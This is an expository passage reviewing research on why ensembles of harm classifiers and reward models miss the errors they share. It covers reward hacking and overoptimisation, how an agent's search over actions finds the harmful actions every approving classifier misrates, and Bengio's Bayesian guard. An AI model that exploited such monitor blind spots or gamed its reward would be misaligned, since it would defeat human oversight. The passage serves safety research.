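Disagreement between ensemble members should reveal the gap, but Young proves that in one training regime the disagreement disappears while the gap remains. For example, each member could be trained on many simulated platforms, where the word is a slur on half of them and an in-joke on the rest, and nothing in the ordinary comments shows which. The best prediction for the word is 0.5, so with enough training every member gives 0.5. The entropy formula then gives 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic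 uncertainty, the same result as for the satire.

In an experiment with eight small networks and ε at 10%, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.53 bits, while the ensemble's estimate fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 bits after 30,000. This regime describes models that learn from many different tasks or contexts, so it fits a language model that judges messages from examples in its prompt better than it fits a toxicity classifier trained once on one platform's comments.

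For the second situation, Young analyses a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training adjusts only those combinations of weights that affect the predictions on the training examples, and the other combinations keep their random starting values. The variance between members for a new message x is therefore

α² ‖Px‖²

where α is the spread of the starting weights and Px is the part of x that no combination of training examples covers. If our prior belief about the true weights has spread τ, the correct variance is τ²‖Px‖². Doubling the starting spread quadruples the disagreement although nobody knows any less. Ensembles of 256 such models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

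The ratio (α/τ)² is the same for every message, however, so disagreement in this linear case still ranks messages correctly by how little information the data provide about them, although its size is arbitrary. Fine-tuned classifiers typically start with the same pretrained weights and differ only in a small final layer. By the same reasoning, these small initial differences would produce little disagreement, which fits the weak results that Seligmann and colleagues got from ensembles on text.

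Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement also shrinks as models grow. If each ensemble member is an average of many networks, the averages converge and their disagreement vanishes. Kirsch suggests that a very wide network may behave like such an average internally. On handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. Their disagreement still became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing, so the ranking held here too. The explanation is still a hypothesis, but a team that moves to a larger classifier can't keep its old disagreement threshold.

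### Why a search finds the shared mistakes

A ranking that is right for most messages may be good enough to choose what to label, but it may not be when another system uses the scores to choose actions.

Suppose an AI agent can choose from 10,000 actions, and an ensemble of harm classifiers must approve its choice. Ten of the actions are harmful, but every classifier confidently rates them safe. The ensemble's error rate is 0.1%, which would look excellent in an ordinary test, and an agent that picked at random would do harm one time in a thousand. But if the ten harmful actions also achieve the task best, an agent that compares 100 random candidates and takes the best approved one has about a 10% chance of picking a harmful action. The chance rises to 65% with 1,000 candidates and 100% with all 10,000.

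Penalising disagreement can lower the error rate without stopping the agent from choosing a harmful action. Suppose the members disagreed about another 90 harmful actions, and a penalty removes all of them. The harmful share of the actions falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the agent that compares all the actions still picks one of the ten remaining harmful ones.

The count assumes that the harmful actions are better at the task. If they weren't, the search wouldn't favour them and the risk would stay near one in a thousand. This assumption is unnecessary when a system trains directly on the classifier's score, because an action can get a high safety score either because it is safe or because the classifier overestimates its safety, and choosing the highest score favours both.

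Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help. They split each judge's error into a part c that all J judges share and a part u that differs between them:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding judges shrinks only the second term of the first line, and the shared error doesn't appear in the disagreement. If both variances are 1, the average error has a variance of 2 with one judge, 1.2 with five and 1.01 with a hundred. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal c. If we assume that an action's true quality is higher by some amount and every judge's error is lower by the same amount, the scores stay the same. Finding c therefore requires outside evidence about quality, such as a human label.

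They then bound how far the average score overstates the quality of the best-scoring of K candidates. Apart from any constant offset, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln K). For bell-shaped errors, v is the variance of the average error, so the limit is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. This slow growth depends on the shape of the errors. If we count each of the ten harmful actions as an error of 1 and every other action as 0, the standard deviation is only 0.03, and the chosen action's error is about 32 times as large. Variance can be small even when some errors are large, provided they are rare, and Afrin and Shihab warn that variance alone doesn't justify the bound.

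### What reward-model ensembles gained

The best experiments on this come from work on reward models, whose scores developers use to train a language model or choose among its replies. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when the scores keep rising while the replies get worse.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models from the same pretrained network. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance between members. The table shows the result of each rule for invented safety scores on two harmful replies, with λ set to 1.

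| | One member objects: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | No member objects: 0.9 five times |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.64 | 0.90 |

A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the training data. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then generated up to 12,500 replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Compared with single reward models, ensembles improved the final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

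Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality considerably. With noisy labels, disagreement between members rose about two and a half times during training on their mean score, but only about 20% when Coste and colleagues penalised it. So the language model had been moving towards replies on which the members disagreed, and penalising disagreement largely stopped this.

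The ensemble members disagreed much more from the start when the labels were noisy. Some of this increase reflects epistemic uncertainty, since noisy labels provide less information, but the increase also means that a variance penalty may push a system away from contested replies that the reward models have already learned as well as they can.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion with human preference labels. They pretrained five networks from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, for dialogue and two kinds of summary. The 25 reward models for each task were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when they picked the best of 16 outputs, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy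 on ordinary test data is evidently a poor predictor of how a reward model will behave when it is used to select outputs.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining did best. On the Reddit summaries, selecting with such an ensemble beat the original language model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for members that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Another reward model did the judging, though, and it had learned from the same preference data. This supports the suspicion that a shared pretrained starting point makes members too similar, but even separate pretraining left errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that every member rewarded:

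- In dialogue, the share of replies written as lists rose from about 8% in the human data to about half.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- They also copied about twice as much text from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
- They also dropped most of their numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

According to the researchers, an ensemble's uncertainty is high near the boundary between good and bad replies, where small differences between members matter. Training moves the language model far from that boundary, into regions where all the members extrapolate the same way. None of the five habits is harmful in itself, and the researchers did not train a harmlessness reward model. The mechanism would apply to one, but the size of the effect could differ.

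### Later attempts

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly explained these limits or tried to get round them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three combination rules are special or limiting cases of one formula,

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where r is the uncertain reward and β sets the degree of caution. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the lowest score. If r follows a bell curve, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. The derivation tells developers how strong the penalty should be, provided that the variance tracks real epistemic uncertainty. With five members, Hahami and colleagues point out, the estimated variance itself has a typical error of 71%.

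Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for combining five judges' scores to choose among up to 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Five judges selected slightly better answers than one, but no rule, including the one that penalised disagreement, reliably beat the plain mean. In an earlier test, four of their judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have. The model that wrote the answers solved 3% of the problems, so small differences between rules could easily have gone unnoticed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model against several evaluators on similar problems. Scores rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but during long training the combined score kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

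*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward both where the ensemble disagrees and where human annotators vary. This makes a system cautious about both the satire and unfamiliar cases, which may be what a developer wants. It offers no protection in a gap where the ensemble members agree and no annotator has labelled anything. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises replies whose internal representations lie far from those of ordinary replies, which is the direction Eisenstein and colleagues recommended. It doesn't use disagreement between members, so it can work even when they all agree. But like all distance measures, it can miss a harmful reply whose representation looks ordinary.

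### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose to rely on the most pessimistic plausible theory instead of an average. A theory here is a complete account of how the data arise and how likely each action is to cause harm. The system starts with a prior probability for every theory and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories by their updated probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step:

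true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept

A guard can reject any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a limit.

This handles the missing insult correctly. The slur theory and the in-joke theory each keep a probability of one half no matter how much ordinary traffic arrives. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.025, so the system keeps both theories and the bound is 0.95, whereas averaging over the theories would give 0.5.

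The guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. If nobody had considered that the word might be a slur, no choice of α would help. If the slur theory had a prior of one in a thousand, α would have to be below 0.00005, and the system would have to keep other theories that are nearly as far-fetched. Some of those would predict harm from ordinary actions.

Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler rule for data drawn independently from one fixed source. It uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. The rule is valid once there are enough data, but only if the theories make different predictions about the observations. The two theories about the insult make identical predictions about ordinary traffic. If the slur theory starts with a probability of 4%, its product is 0.038, compared with 0.048 for the in-joke theory. The rule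 would then give a bound of 0.05 forever, even if the word is a slur.

The researchers tested both rules in a small game with ten actions, in which too high a reward causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee again needs an α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guard rejected nearly every action, which prevented explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged over the theories. The limit on risk per action also matters, because a 10% risk at each of the game's 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion.

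For anything larger than a game, nobody can compute these probabilities exactly, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The guard would then be another learned harm classifier with its own errors. Bengio and colleagues list ensuring that the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on this idea to propose a system called Scientist AI, which would block another AI's action when it estimates that the probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a predictor is unlikely to understate harm in a coordinated way if it is trained only to explain a fixed set of data and never rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Their theorem measures safety against the Bayesian answer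 for the available data. They leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude honest mistakes caused by missing data, such as rating the coded insult as innocent because the data contain only the innocent use of the word.
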